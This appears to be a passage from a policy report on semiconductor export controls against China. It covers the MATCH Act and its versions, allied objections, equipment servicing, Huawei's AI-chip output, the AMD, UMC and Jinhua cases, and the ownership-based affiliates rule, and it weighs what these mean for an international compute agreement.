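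News of the plans had leaked for months, and buyers stocked up again, this time on memory. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, later estimated that Huawei had collected 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the ban, most of them from Samsung. Huawei's main AI processor, the Ascend 910C, uses eight stacks, so the stockpile would be enough for about 1.6 million processors.

### Why three sets of rules left gaps

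The American rules depend heavily on who the buyer is and what it makes, while the Dutch and Japanese rules depend mostly on the machine. If an advanced SMIC fab wanted an ordinary etching machine that is on no country's control list, Lam would need an American licence to sell it one and would almost certainly not get it. Tokyo Electron could legally sell the fab a similar machine if the machine fell outside US jurisdiction, because Japan had no equivalent rule about the buyer.

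A fab that claimed to make only older chips could buy machines from all three countries. Officials had to trust the claim or check it, and checking is hard when one company runs several fabs side by side. In 2024 SemiAnalysis pointed to an enclosed bridge between two SMIC buildings, only one of which counted as advanced. Linked companies make it possible to use machines bought for older chips to help make advanced ones on a larger scale.

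The sales figures in the table suggest how much this mattered. They are rough totals from the annual accounts of the five largest equipment makers, whose financial years differ by several months.

| Supplier country | Sales to China, 2022 | Sales to China, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United States (Applied Materials, Lam, KLA) | $15 billion | $21 billion |
| Netherlands (ASML) | $3 billion | $11 billion |
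| Japan (Tokyo Electron) | $4 billion | $7 billion |

An investigation by the US House of Representatives' Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that the same five companies' sales to China reached $38 billion in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. All three countries sold more to China after the controls than before, but American sales grew by about 40% while ASML's more than tripled. ASML's grew partly because it could fill old orders when other customers postponed theirs. Many of these machines went to fabs that make chips for cars and appliances. The totals are therefore a poor measure of how many machines helped China make AI chips, but they show that the controls never came close to a general embargo.

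### The MATCH Act as introduced

American toolmakers had complained about the mismatch for years. On April 2, 2026, Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act to address it. FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that supports the bill, lists ten original cosponsors in the House, five from each party.

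The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would give officials 60 days to draw up two lists. The first would cover equipment and components that no "country of concern" (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia) makes in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. It would have to include certain tools for memory chips and every immersion DUV scanner, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". (Overlay is how precisely a scanner lines up one layer with the last, and existing rules use it to separate newer scanners from older ones.) The bill would require countrywide controls on this equipment, which means a policy of denial for every buyer in China, including one that makes 28-nanometre chips for cars. It would exempt existing plants that a company from outside the countries of concern still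 owns and operates.

The second list would cover facilities, and those on it could receive nothing under US jurisdiction, not even a pump. The bill's opening statement names 15 companies as crucial to China's effort: the chip companies SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC, and ten equipment firms, including Naura, AMEC and SMEE. The statement has no legal force, but the bill's definitions cover any plant that one of the five chip companies or any Chinese equipment firm owns, controls or has ever owned. They also cover plants linked to these firms by joint ventures or research agreements.

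American diplomats would have 150 days from the bill's enactment to get the allies to adopt the same controls, with one extension of up to 90 days for allies that were making visible progress. If an ally missed the deadline, the United States would impose the controls on that country's exports. It would claim jurisdiction over any machine that contained any controlled American content, or even one chip made with American technology. This would in effect remove the exemption that the Netherlands and Japan got in December 2024.

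If ASML wanted to ship the imaginary $60 million immersion scanner from the Netherlands to a Chinese maker of car chips today, the Dutch government would decide whether to allow it. Under the bill, the United States would decide instead, and would refuse, if the Dutch government had not matched the American controls in time.

The United States could also enforce its claim of jurisdiction by withholding parts. The bill would let officials restrict what foreign companies do with essential American components, and ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes light sources for its scanners in San Diego. ASML might contest American jurisdiction, but it would struggle to build scanners without those light sources. If an ally later adopted matching controls, the United States could lift its own. It would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had seriously weakened its rules. The act would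 expire after five years.

The bill's servicing provisions may be its most important part. They define servicing to include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training, troubleshooting and advice on maintenance, whether in person or remote. The bill requires a policy of denial for servicing at the listed facilities, and its countrywide controls extend that policy to listed machines in most other Chinese fabs. The bill would therefore restrict servicing of machines that China bought legally years ago.

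### The House, Senate and defence-bill versions

Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate companion bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, with another Republican and two Democrats, including Chuck Schumer. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee.

Within three weeks, Baumgartner himself offered a less strict version in the House, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

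| | Bill as introduced | April substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Sales of listed machines | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence |
| Immersion scanners | All, by name | By reference to US control-list entries |
| Chinese companies | 15 named | List dropped |

Even without the list, the substitute still covers any plant of a Chinese toolmaker, as well as plants of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC that were already under American restrictions at the start of 2026. It no longer mentions Huawei, Hua Hong, or plants linked to the listed firms by joint ventures. It apparently still covers all immersion scanners, because it refers to a control-list entry for scanners and sets aside what seems to be the overlay test.

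The change on servicing is less clear. The substitute calls only for a licence requirement, which could mean that officials approve most requests. But it also requires them to certify to Congress every year that they review servicing requests "under the same standard", right after a clause that requires a presumption of denial for sales, so the same presumption could apply to servicing.

The substitute also added a clause to protect American companies, under which nothing in it would direct officials to impose controls on those companies that allied controls do not match in practice. Baumgartner kept this clause and the longer deadlines in the version he offered for the annual defence bill in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). That version would also have officials consult allies when drawing up the lists and let officials keep their reports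 to Congress confidential.

The longer deadlines give China up to 300 days' notice before the rule binds, which it could use to stockpile equipment. At the rate at which ASML sold to China in 2024, 300 days would be enough for about $9 billion of sales. The drafters anticipated this, and require officials who grant an extension to certify that it is worth the risk of stockpiling and to report what they have done to prevent it.

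Reports from early December 2026 conflict on what happened next. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), published on the morning of December 8, quotes Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, as saying that the MATCH Act was too broad and might slip to the next year. Later that day, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that House and Senate negotiators had agreed on, based on the committee's June bill and the bill the House passed in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' copy, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is time-stamped 5:30 that afternoon.

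The defense bill includes the MATCH Act, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. They cite Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, as saying that the final version was softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can buy today. They do not say how long the allies would have to align or what happened to the servicing rules. The House could vote that week, and the bill was not law as of December 9. If Congress enacted it at the end of December with the 240-day deadline from the earlier House versions, the allies would have until late August 2027, or late October with the extension.

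### What the allies and China object to

The Dutch government's main objection to the bill is that the Netherlands must decide for itself what Dutch companies export to China, as trade minister Sjoerdsma has argued. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November the government called the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) adds that the government also cited the economic risk. Sjoerdsma and Prime Minister Jetten both promised to do everything in their power to stop the bill, and Sjoerdsma flew to Washington the week the final text came out. The Hague Insider's *Inside the Dutch lobby against the MATCH Act* (2026) describes the effort as a last-minute offensive in a fight increasingly beyond Dutch control.

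The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, similarly argued that allies should agree on export restrictions by consultation and that none should impose them on the others. Japan has as much reason to worry, because the bill would also apply to Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron.

ASML's concern is largely financial, since China brings in about a fifth of its revenue. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), drawing on the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, reports that up to $9 billion of sales were at risk under an earlier version of the bill, which barred both sales and servicing. The softened text presumably threatens less. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in 2024 that the American restrictions were becoming more economically motivated and harder to justify on national security grounds.

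Beijing called the curbs a threat to global supply chains in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), when Congress moved to put the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips into the defence bill. China can disrupt those supply chains itself, because it refines most of the world's rare earth metals. In October 2025 it announced controls on these metals that copied the foreign direct product rule, but it suspended most of the controls the next month.

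The sponsors reply that the present rules punish the wrong companies. FDD Action (2026) argues that American toolmakers face tougher restrictions than their Dutch and Japanese rivals, and that China uses front companies to get around controls on named buyers. John Moolenaar, a cosponsor who chairs the House's China committee, said the bill would close loopholes, according to the news agency ANI. Baumgartner defended the final version as a way to keep the world's most advanced chipmaking equipment from China. Another possible reply is that, under the bill, an ally that adopts matching controls keeps authority over its own licences.

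That reply doesn't really answer the Dutch objection, because a government that may decide for itself only if it agrees with Washington has little choice. But the sponsors are right about the gaps, and the Dutch have not proposed another way to close them.

A compute agreement could make this dispute worse. Dutch officials already resent American influence over ASML. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could each veto the company's sales of machines for AI chips, and the Netherlands would have no vote. The supplier countries would probably insist on having one.

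### What happens when the maker stops servicing

Chipmaking machines need constant maintenance. The ultraviolet laser in an immersion scanner can fire 6,000 pulses a second, and the chamber that produces the light lasts for very roughly 60 billion pulses. The chamber would wear out in less than four months if the laser fired continuously, or in about a year if it fired a third of the time, which is perhaps more realistic. ASML's Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton make nearly all of these light sources, and the House versions of the MATCH Act from April and June mention them as possible chokepoints.

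Other parts wear out faster but are easier to replace. Plasma eats away the silicon and quartz rings inside an etching machine within weeks, but many independent firms make copies. Without proper calibration, a scanner usually keeps running, but the chip layers line up less and less well and more of the chips fail. Expired software keys can shut down some functions at once.

In August 2024 Bloomberg reported that some ASML machines in China might stop working within about a year if ASML could no longer maintain them. The claim came from unnamed people and nobody has tested it publicly, so it remains unconfirmed, although it is consistent with the calculation for the laser.

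Two real withdrawals had very different results. In October 2018 the United States put Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed memory maker, on the Entity List while the company was still preparing a new plant costing more than $5 billion for production. Engineers from American suppliers left within days, and within months the plant had almost stopped work.

YMTC lost its American engineers in October 2022. It laid off staff and delayed its expansion, but its existing production lines kept running. By early 2025 TechInsights had found a new YMTC memory chip with about 270 layers, more than twice the threshold in the American rule.

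The companies also differed in other ways, as YMTC had more money, more experience and better access to Chinese-made tools. But the contrast makes sense technically, because the supplier's engineers do their most difficult work during installation and the first months of production. Withdrawing them early can force a fab to close. Once the fab's own engineers have run the process for some years, losing the supplier's engineers mostly slows production.

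To maintain their machines without the manufacturer's help, owners can stockpile parts before a ban, take parts from spare machines, buy through dealers in third countries and hire the manufacturer's former employees. In December 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people, reported that Chinese fabs had also upgraded older ASML scanners with secondhand stages, lenses and sensors. If that is right, a limit based on a scanner's overlay when it left the factory does not reliably restrict what the scanner can do later.

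Withdrawing service would therefore be a slow way to enforce a compute agreement. Suppose a non-member's fab processes only 1,000 wafers a month, with 60 large processors to a wafer, and 90% of them fail. It would still make 72,000 working processors a year, more than enough to break the MIRI draft's training limit. To use this measure against a new fab, members would have to withdraw service before it started production. They would also need a common rule, because the allies' powers over services are much narrower than the American ones, and Dutch and Japanese engineers can often stay at a fab today when American engineers leave.

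### How many AI chips China makes

Huawei designs most of China's leading AI processors and SMIC makes them. Estimates of their output vary widely. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000.

Much of the gap between the estimates comes from what people count. Some of the silicon in Huawei's chips came from TSMC rather than SMIC. Huawei ordered through intermediaries, and TSMC unwittingly made between two and three million Ascend dies (the bare pieces of silicon inside a processor), two of which go into each Ascend 910C. Until its stockpile runs out, a company that assembles processors from Taiwanese dies and Korean memory can ship far more than its country can make. Kessler's estimate is closer to what China could produce by itself, while the higher one also reflects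 diversion and stockpiling.

Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. SemiAnalysis expected memory to be the tighter limit. It thought CXMT might make around two million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in 2026, enough for only about 250,000 of these processors. Whatever remained of the stockpile would add to that.

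McGuire, in a late 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, compared total computing power instead of counting chips. Even with generous assumptions about Huawei's production, he estimated the company would make about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. He concluded that the controls were working and should stay. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called the controls on AI chips a failure in May 2025, arguing that they had lost American companies the Chinese market and spurred on their Chinese rivals. McGuire favours strict controls and Huang wants to sell to China, so neither is neutral. They are also partly answering different questions, because China's output can grow quickly and still fall further behind Nvidia's.

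The controls on machines have probably had most of their effect by denying China EUV scanners. SMIC has kept advancing without them, and in December 2025 TechInsights identified a phone processor made with a newer SMIC process, though one less dense than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. By then TSMC was starting mass production of 2-nanometre chips. The controls on immersion scanners and other tools came late and had gaps, and it is hard to say how much they added. SMIC might have had trouble raising its yields even with unrestricted access to everything except EUV.

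The controls look fairly successful if the aim was to keep China well behind the leaders, but they would have fallen far short of enforcing a limit on computing power. An Ascend 910C has roughly four-fifths of the speed of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. At half their peak speed, 5,000 of them would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations in about six days. Even by Kessler's low estimate, one year's production would be enough for 40 such clusters.

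TechInsights, a company that buys products and takes them apart, made the most important discoveries in this case. It found SMIC's 7-nanometre process in a bitcoin miner in 2022 and again in a Huawei phone in 2023. In 2024 it found a TSMC die inside a Huawei AI processor, and TSMC alerted the US government. If a country made AI chips only for its own guarded data centres, TechInsights would not be able to buy them on the market.

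## Joint ventures and linked companies in China's chip industry

A foreign partner can give a chip company a working design, a production process and people who have run that process before, which a machine supplier usually can't provide. In 2016 the American company AMD and the Taiwanese company UMC both became partners of this kind in China. The US government acted against both partnerships, but only two to three years later. Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, seems to have got help instead from other Chinese companies, which analysts say could buy machines that Huawei could not.

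### AMD's processor licence

AMD designs processors and pays other companies to make them. By early 2016, years of weak sales had left it short of money. That February it licensed a processor design to its joint venture with THATIC, a Chinese investment company that US officials later identified as majority-owned by Sugon, a maker of supercomputers.

The partners set up two companies, HMC and Hygon. AMD owned 51% of HMC and 30% of Hygon, and THATIC owned the rest. AMD reported in its 2019 accounts that it had paid for its shares with patents and had no duty to fund the venture, because THATIC supplied the money. The licence fee was $293 million, payable in stages, plus royalties on sales.

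*Testing a Chinese x86 CPU* (Cutress and Wilson, 2020) describes how AMD, HMC and Hygon worked together. AMD licensed the core of its first Zen processors to HMC. HMC showed Hygon the chip's floor plan but not the design code behind it. Hygon suggested changes, which AMD engineers at HMC accepted or rejected. Hygon then ordered chips from HMC, which had the contract manufacturer GlobalFoundries make them. Hygon packaged the chips in China and sold them there as Chinese products.

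This roundabout structure probably had more to do with Intel than with export law. AMD and Intel share patents on the x86 design that most servers use. According to AMD's 2017 annual report (Form *10-K*), the agreement with Intel does not allow AMD to make chips for third parties. If HMC was an AMD subsidiary, AMD could argue that HMC's chips were its own.

Cutress and Wilson tested two Hygon systems and found the layout of AMD's core essentially unchanged. Chinese encryption methods had replaced Western ones, and several common operations ran at half the speed they did on AMD's own server chips. They suspected that AMD had slowed these operations to satisfy US export rules.

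In June 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that AMD had used a Chinese joint venture to sidestep US regulations and that Pentagon officials had tried to unwind the deal. CRN's *AMD Disputes WSJ Story Claiming Chinese Joint Ventures Sidestepped U.S. Regulations* gives the company's reply. AMD said it had briefed the Defense and Commerce Departments before forming the venture, that no agency had objected, and that the Commerce Department had told it the technology was not restricted. Both accounts could be true. Officials may have disliked the deal but lacked the legal power to stop it, because the licensed design was below the performance limits in the export rules.

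A few days before the article appeared, the Commerce Department had used a power that did not depend on those limits. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) listed Sugon, THATIC, Hygon and HMC, along with a military computing institute. The main reason was that Sugon had publicly acknowledged military uses of its supercomputers. The other three companies, including HMC, whose majority owner was American, were listed because of their ownership links to Sugon. From June 24, sending any of the listed entities an item under US jurisdiction required a licence, and applications faced a presumption of denial.

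After the listing, AMD stopped its technical help, and HMC could no longer order chips from GlobalFoundries. But AMD had already completed every technology milestone in a follow-up agreement with the venture, for which it recorded $86 million of revenue in 2018. The listing could not reverse the fact that the Chinese partners had the design and that their engineers had spent about three years learning how AMD's staff adapted it.

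AMD said at the time that its safeguards left no practical way to reverse-engineer the core or to extend the design from one generation to the next. Hygon's later progress makes that claim hard to believe. Its best chip before the listing had 32 cores, but in June 2026 it presented a server processor with up to 128 cores and 512 threads (Mujtaba, 2026, *Hygon's 128-Core & 512-Thread C86 CPU Targets Intel Xeon*). THATIC, now called Hygon Information Technology, increased its revenue by 58% in the first nine months of 2026, partly because of demand for its AI chips (Li, 2026, *Hygon's revenue jumps 58% on AI chip demand*).

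Hygon's new processor runs four threads on each core, while AMD's Zen cores run two, so it is not a copy, and Hygon's engineers must have redesigned a good deal. Outsiders cannot tell how much the licence helped them. They might have reached the same point without AMD, but probably years later.

Because the venture never owned a fab, one foreign manufacturer could easily interrupt its production by refusing its orders, but the design was no easier to take back.

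### AMD's packaging plants in Suzhou and Penang

AMD's other Chinese partnership did include factories. In April 2016, AMD sold an 85% stake in its packaging plants in Suzhou, China, and Penang, Malaysia, to affiliates of Nantong Fujitsu Microelectronics, now called Tongfu, and kept 15%. Packaging plants test finished chips and mount them on a base that connects them to the rest of a computer. AMD received about $371 million from the sale, according to *NFME and AMD Close $436M Transaction and Launch New JV* (Lamandé, 2016).

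Wilcox (2026), in *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach*, examined what Tongfu told China's stock market regulator about its purchase of shares in two AMD plants. AMD had given the plants a free, permanent and irrevocable licence to its packaging technology. The licence continues even if AMD sells its remaining shares. It covers only those two sites, but they may use the technology for any customer. China's state chip investment fund supplied about three-quarters of the purchase money. The US committee that screens foreign investments did not review the sale.

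In 2016 packaging seemed routine. It has since become a bottleneck for AI chips because it joins a processor to its high-bandwidth memory. In early 2025 the United States published a list of approved packaging companies and began requiring licences for advanced chips packaged by any other company. No Chinese company is on the list, and the Penang plant can't qualify because its parent company is headquartered in China.

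Tongfu's filing names Huawei's chip design arm, HiSilicon, as an important customer. Wilcox found no public record that Tongfu has used AMD's technology for anyone except AMD, and Tongfu has declined to say whether the Penang plant packages Huawei's AI chips.

Wilcox concludes that US controls cannot reach the technology, which seems slightly too strong. The licence binds AMD, not the US government, which could still put Tongfu on the Entity List and cut off its supplies. The technology is also about ten years old, and AMD itself relies on TSMC to package its MI300X AI processor. But Wilcox argues that the licensed methods are a foundation for the newer ones, and Tongfu's engineers would keep their skills whatever the US government did.

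A listing would also hurt AMD, which kept only a small stake in the two plants but now depends heavily on them. It bought $574 million of services from them in 2018 and $1.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025, and Wilcox thinks no other supplier could take on that volume. Under a compute agreement, a member state whose companies relied on a foreign plant in this way would probably be slow to support action against that plant.

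### UMC and Fujian Jinhua

In May 2016 UMC, Taiwan's second-largest contract chipmaker, agreed with Fujian Jinhua, a new state-owned company in south-eastern China, to develop a process for making memory chips (DRAM). Jinhua would pay roughly $700 million for research equipment and development work. UMC's engineers would develop the process in Taiwan, and Jinhua would use it in a large new fab. The two companies would share the technology. The Taiwanese government approved the arrangement, which was a contract rather than a jointly owned company.

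UMC had little recent experience with DRAM. Samsung, SK Hynix and the American company Micron made nearly all the world's DRAM, and none would license a current process to a Chinese rival. According to a later US indictment, UMC got much of what it needed from Micron's former employees. Stephen Chen, who had run a Micron subsidiary in Taiwan, joined UMC in 2015, arranged the agreement with Jinhua, and became Jinhua's president in 2017. UMC also hired two of Micron's engineers, one of whom had downloaded more than 900 confidential files before leaving.

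Taiwanese investigators searched UMC's offices in February 2017 after Micron complained, and Micron sued UMC and Jinhua in California that December. In January 2018 the two companies sued Micron in Fujian for patent infringement, and a court there temporarily banned sales of some Micron products in China.

Meanwhile, Jinhua finished its building and installed its first production line. On October 29, 2018, BIS announced it was adding Jinhua to the Entity List. BIS said the fab was close to completion, probably relied on American-origin technology, and threatened the survival of American suppliers of memory for military systems. Three days later, the Justice Department unsealed its indictment of UMC, Jinhua, Chen and the two engineers.

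UMC suspended its work for Jinhua at once. Engineers from the American equipment makers, who were still installing machines and tuning the line, left the plant within days. By early 2019 Jinhua was running out of parts and materials, and it told suppliers it would stop production in March, the Financial Times reported. In June a Tokyo Electron executive told Reuters that the company would not supply Chinese customers that its American competitors were barred from serving, although no Japanese rule required this.

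Memory prices fell sharply that winter, which would have hurt any new producer. But CXMT, another state-backed DRAM company founded in 2016, stayed off the Entity List, began mass production in 2019 and has since become China's largest DRAM maker. The comparison isn't perfect, because Jinhua had other weaknesses, including its reliance on UMC, but it strongly suggests that the listing and the loss of UMC stopped Jinhua, rather than the market.

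The criminal case moved much more slowly. UMC (2020) announced in October 2020 that it had pleaded guilty to one count of receiving and possessing a stolen trade secret and would pay $60 million. According to the Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case*, UMC also agreed to help prosecute Jinhua. In return, prosecutors dropped the more serious charges of conspiracy and economic espionage. The law firm blog Crowell Trade Secrets Trends ranks the fine as the second-largest ever in an American criminal trade secret case.

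In February 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco acquitted Jinhua, UMC's partner, after a trial without a jury. Although UMC had helped the prosecution, the judge found that prosecutors had not proved beyond reasonable doubt that Jinhua obtained and used Micron's secrets. Micron had settled its own dispute with Jinhua two months earlier.

By the time a court found the case against Jinhua unproven, the listing had kept its fab from serious production for five years. BIS can list a company if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company threatens American interests, a much lower standard than a criminal court applies. To stop a fab before it started up, members of a compute agreement would need a similar power to act on suspicion. They would sometimes be wrong, and a state outside the agreement would have no reason to accept their judgement.

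Two things made Jinhua unusually easy to stop. First, it lost its equipment engineers and its process developer, UMC, in the same week, before its own staff could run the line. Second, UMC had American customers and a listing on the New York Stock Exchange, so it risked losing far more by staying than the few hundred million dollars of development fees it would give up by leaving. A partner with no business in the member states would have had less reason to leave.

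Discovery also depended on a complaint from Micron, which had lost trade secrets and faced a new competitor. If UMC had developed the process honestly, Micron would have had no theft to report. Members of the agreement would therefore have less warning if a non-member paid a willing company for technology that the company owned.

The machines stayed in Fujian, and in 2024 The Information reported that Jinhua had joined a Huawei-led group trying to make high-bandwidth memory by 2026. If so, a plant that the United States had stopped from making ordinary memory might return as a supplier for AI chips. Members of an agreement that stop production at a fab would have to decide what happens to its equipment, or they may only delay the problem.

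### The fabs linked to Huawei

The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and soon cut it off from TSMC. Huawei then began to build its own supply chain. In August 2023 Bloomberg reported a warning from the American chip industry's trade association that Huawei was buying and building fabs under other companies' names.

Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, tried to map this network for SemiAnalysis by combining a partial chart of who controls which company with satellite photographs of the sites. One of the companies, PXW, makes advanced processors and is run by a former Huawei executive. BIS listed it in December 2022. Across the street from PXW in Shenzhen, an unlisted company called Pengjin was building a fab, which it said would make chips from gallium nitride, a material for power electronics. A third company, Pensun, was building next to an SMIC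 plant.

Patel and colleagues estimated that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. That would make the network the world's fourth-largest buyer. More than half the equipment came from American companies.

This evidence shows that unlisted companies with apparent links to Huawei were building fabs beside listed ones and were free to buy foreign machines, but not that any particular machine moved from one site to the other. The $7.3 billion is an estimate, and Patel and colleagues argue for tighter controls. Still, US officials apparently took the links seriously. Five weeks after the article appeared, BIS added Pensun and SwaySure, a memory maker in the same network, to the Entity List.

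The companies had time to buy equipment before the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed them. BIS adds a company by a majority vote of a committee from several departments, and the committee needs specific facts about the company. Investors can register a new company in days. If the new company's fab is next to a listed company's fab, the two can share machines, much as SMIC's linked buildings could. The two companies can also have a machine delivered to a warehouse and decide later where to install it.

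A seller breaks US law if it knowingly takes part in such a plan, but one that doesn't know about the plan may have done nothing wrong and has little commercial reason to ask many questions. A fab that makes gallium nitride power chips has no use for many of the tools on a 7-nanometre processor line, so the seller's engineers might well find an order for them odd, and the order could reveal what the fab really plans to make.

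Advanced machines also send data about their condition to the manufacturer's support staff. These data might show that a machine had been moved or was running an unexpected process, although Patel and colleagues say Chinese security law stops American companies from sharing them abroad. An agreement that included China could require owners to share the data with inspectors. If China stayed out, the manufacturers would have to rely on what their own engineers saw.

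Patel and colleagues conclude that officials should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable and assume that they can't control how a machine is used once it is in the country. They propose monthly updates to the Entity List, checks of what is located near each buyer, and repeated inspections after installation. They would also consider claiming US jurisdiction over any machine with American content, though they admit that this would anger allies and encourage foreign suppliers to remove American parts. Treating every fab alike would be simple to enforce, but it would restrict many plants that really do make chips for cars and appliances.

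### The affiliates rule of September 2025

Before September 2025, a listing covered a company and its branches in the same country, but not its legally separate subsidiaries. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) acknowledges that listed companies could set up new companies to deceive sellers, and that BIS had to keep publishing new names to catch up.

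The new rule, which took effect on September 29, extended the restrictions to any foreign company that is at least 50% owned by one or more listed companies. The US Treasury has long used the same test for financial sanctions. It works in three steps:

- The seller adds up the shares of all listed owners. If one listed company holds 35% of a fab and another holds 15%, the total is 50%, and the rule applies.
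- If the two owners face different restrictions, the fab gets the stricter ones.
- The rule then passes down the chain. If this fab owns 50% of another company, the rule also covers that company, although the two listed owners have an indirect stake of only 25% in it.

The seller is responsible for finding out who owns its customer, and it can be liable even for an honest mistake. If it can't work out the ownership percentages, it must resolve the doubt, find an exception or apply for a licence. A large minority stake or a shared board member does not trigger the restrictions, but BIS calls either one a "red flag" that the seller must investigate. BIS also kept the power to list a company by name when the stake is below 50%, and it invited comments on whether the threshold should be lower.

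After trade talks with China, BIS suspended the rule from November 10, 2025, six weeks after it took effect. Under BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), the rule would have returned automatically a year later, but BIS extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, as part of what DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) describes as a truce. On November 9, 2026, China announced that it would suspend its own export controls on 16 American companies and institutions for two more months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

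The old standard applies for now, and the rule will return in January unless BIS extends the suspension again. BIS estimated that a year's suspension would mean only 245 fewer licence applications, but this is a poor guide to how much trade the rule would stop, since few sellers apply when they expect a refusal.

A measure meant to prevent evasion had become something to trade for concessions on other subjects. Members of a compute agreement would also be tempted to trade away their rules on affiliates, especially if these were national regulations that one government could suspend on its own. Putting the rules in the agreement itself would make them harder to trade away.

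### Why a 50% test misses a consortium

Suppose five investors build a fab together.

| Owner | On the Entity List? | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Yes | 25% |
| Toolmaker | Yes | 24% |
| City investment fund | No | 21% |
| Chip designer | No | 15% |
| Foreign memory company | No | 15% |

The listed owners hold 49%, so the affiliates rule would not apply. The chipmaker could still appoint the managers, supply the production process and buy the whole output under a long contract. If the toolmaker bought one more percentage point, the fab would immediately face all the restrictions that apply to its most restricted owner, so the owners would have the city fund buy that share instead.

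A 25% threshold would cover this fab, but not if the toolmaker sold its 24% stake to the city fund and the chipmaker sold one percentage point of its own. The listed share would then fall to 24%, and the contracts could stay unchanged. A lower threshold would make this restructuring more expensive, but it would also cover more companies in which a listed firm is only a passive investor.

The real ventures show the same weakness. The table applies the 50% test to each, assuming BIS had listed only the Chinese company in the second column.

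| Venture | Chinese company's share | Would the test cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hygon | THATIC, 70% | Yes |
| HMC | THATIC, 49% | No |
| Suzhou and Penang packaging plants | Tongfu affiliates, 85% | Yes, if Tongfu owns at least half of its affiliates |
| UMC's work for Jinhua | Jinhua, none | No |

HMC was arguably the more important of AMD's two ventures with THATIC, because it held AMD's design and ordered the chips. BIS had to list HMC by name in 2019, and did so because THATIC owned a substantial share of it and Sugon controlled THATIC. The ownership test would have missed UMC, because UMC was connected to Jinhua by a contract rather than shareholding. Huawei's network may be similar. Bloomberg has reported that a Shenzhen city investment fund backs several companies in it, and if Huawei holds few of their shares, the affiliates rule would not cover them.

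A better rule would also take into account who supplies the process and the engineers, who buys the chips and who can remove the managers. Sellers would find this much harder to establish than ownership percentages, because the contracts that cover these arrangements are usually private. Officials would have to refuse a licence unless the buyer showed them the contracts.

An international ban on selling machines to non-members would avoid part of this problem, because it would apply to a territory. Under the MIRI draft, a buyer outside the member states faces a presumption of denial regardless of who owns it, so setting up a new company nearby would not help. Ownership would still matter for plants inside member states, because investors from a non-member could own part of them. A territorial ban on machines would also not cover a licence like the one AMD gave Tongfu's plants, which transferred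 technology permanently without any sale of new machines.

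## Foreign-owned plants and subsidiaries on the other side of a control

A ban on selling machines to a territory also applies to plants that companies from friendly countries own there. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan run large fabs in China that depend on American machines and parts. American toolmakers, by contrast, own factories in Asian countries with looser export rules than the United States. US officials have had to decide how far their controls should reach in both cases, and they have changed their minds about the fabs in China more than once.

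### The Korean and Taiwanese fabs in China

The Korean plants make DRAM, which companies also stack to make high-bandwidth memory, and NAND flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. The Korean figures in the table are estimates from TrendForce's *Memory Giants’ China Investments Soar in 2025* (2026). The TSMC figure comes from Taiwan's economics ministry, as reported by Fortune (2025).

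| Plant | Owner | Product | Share of the owner's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an | Samsung | NAND | 30–35% of its NAND |
| Dalian | SK Hynix | NAND | 40–45% of its NAND |
| Wuxi | SK Hynix | DRAM | 35–40% of its DRAM |
| Nanjing | TSMC | Processors and other logic chips | About 3% of total capacity |

The Xi'an plant processed around 150,000 wafers a month before an upgrade cut its output by 5 or 6%, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Xi’an NAND Output Reportedly Dips 5%–6% Amid 200+ Layer Shift* (2026). Neither Korean company could quickly replace plants of this size, so cutting off the plants' supplies would hurt an ally and everyone who buys memory long before it hurt China's own chipmakers.

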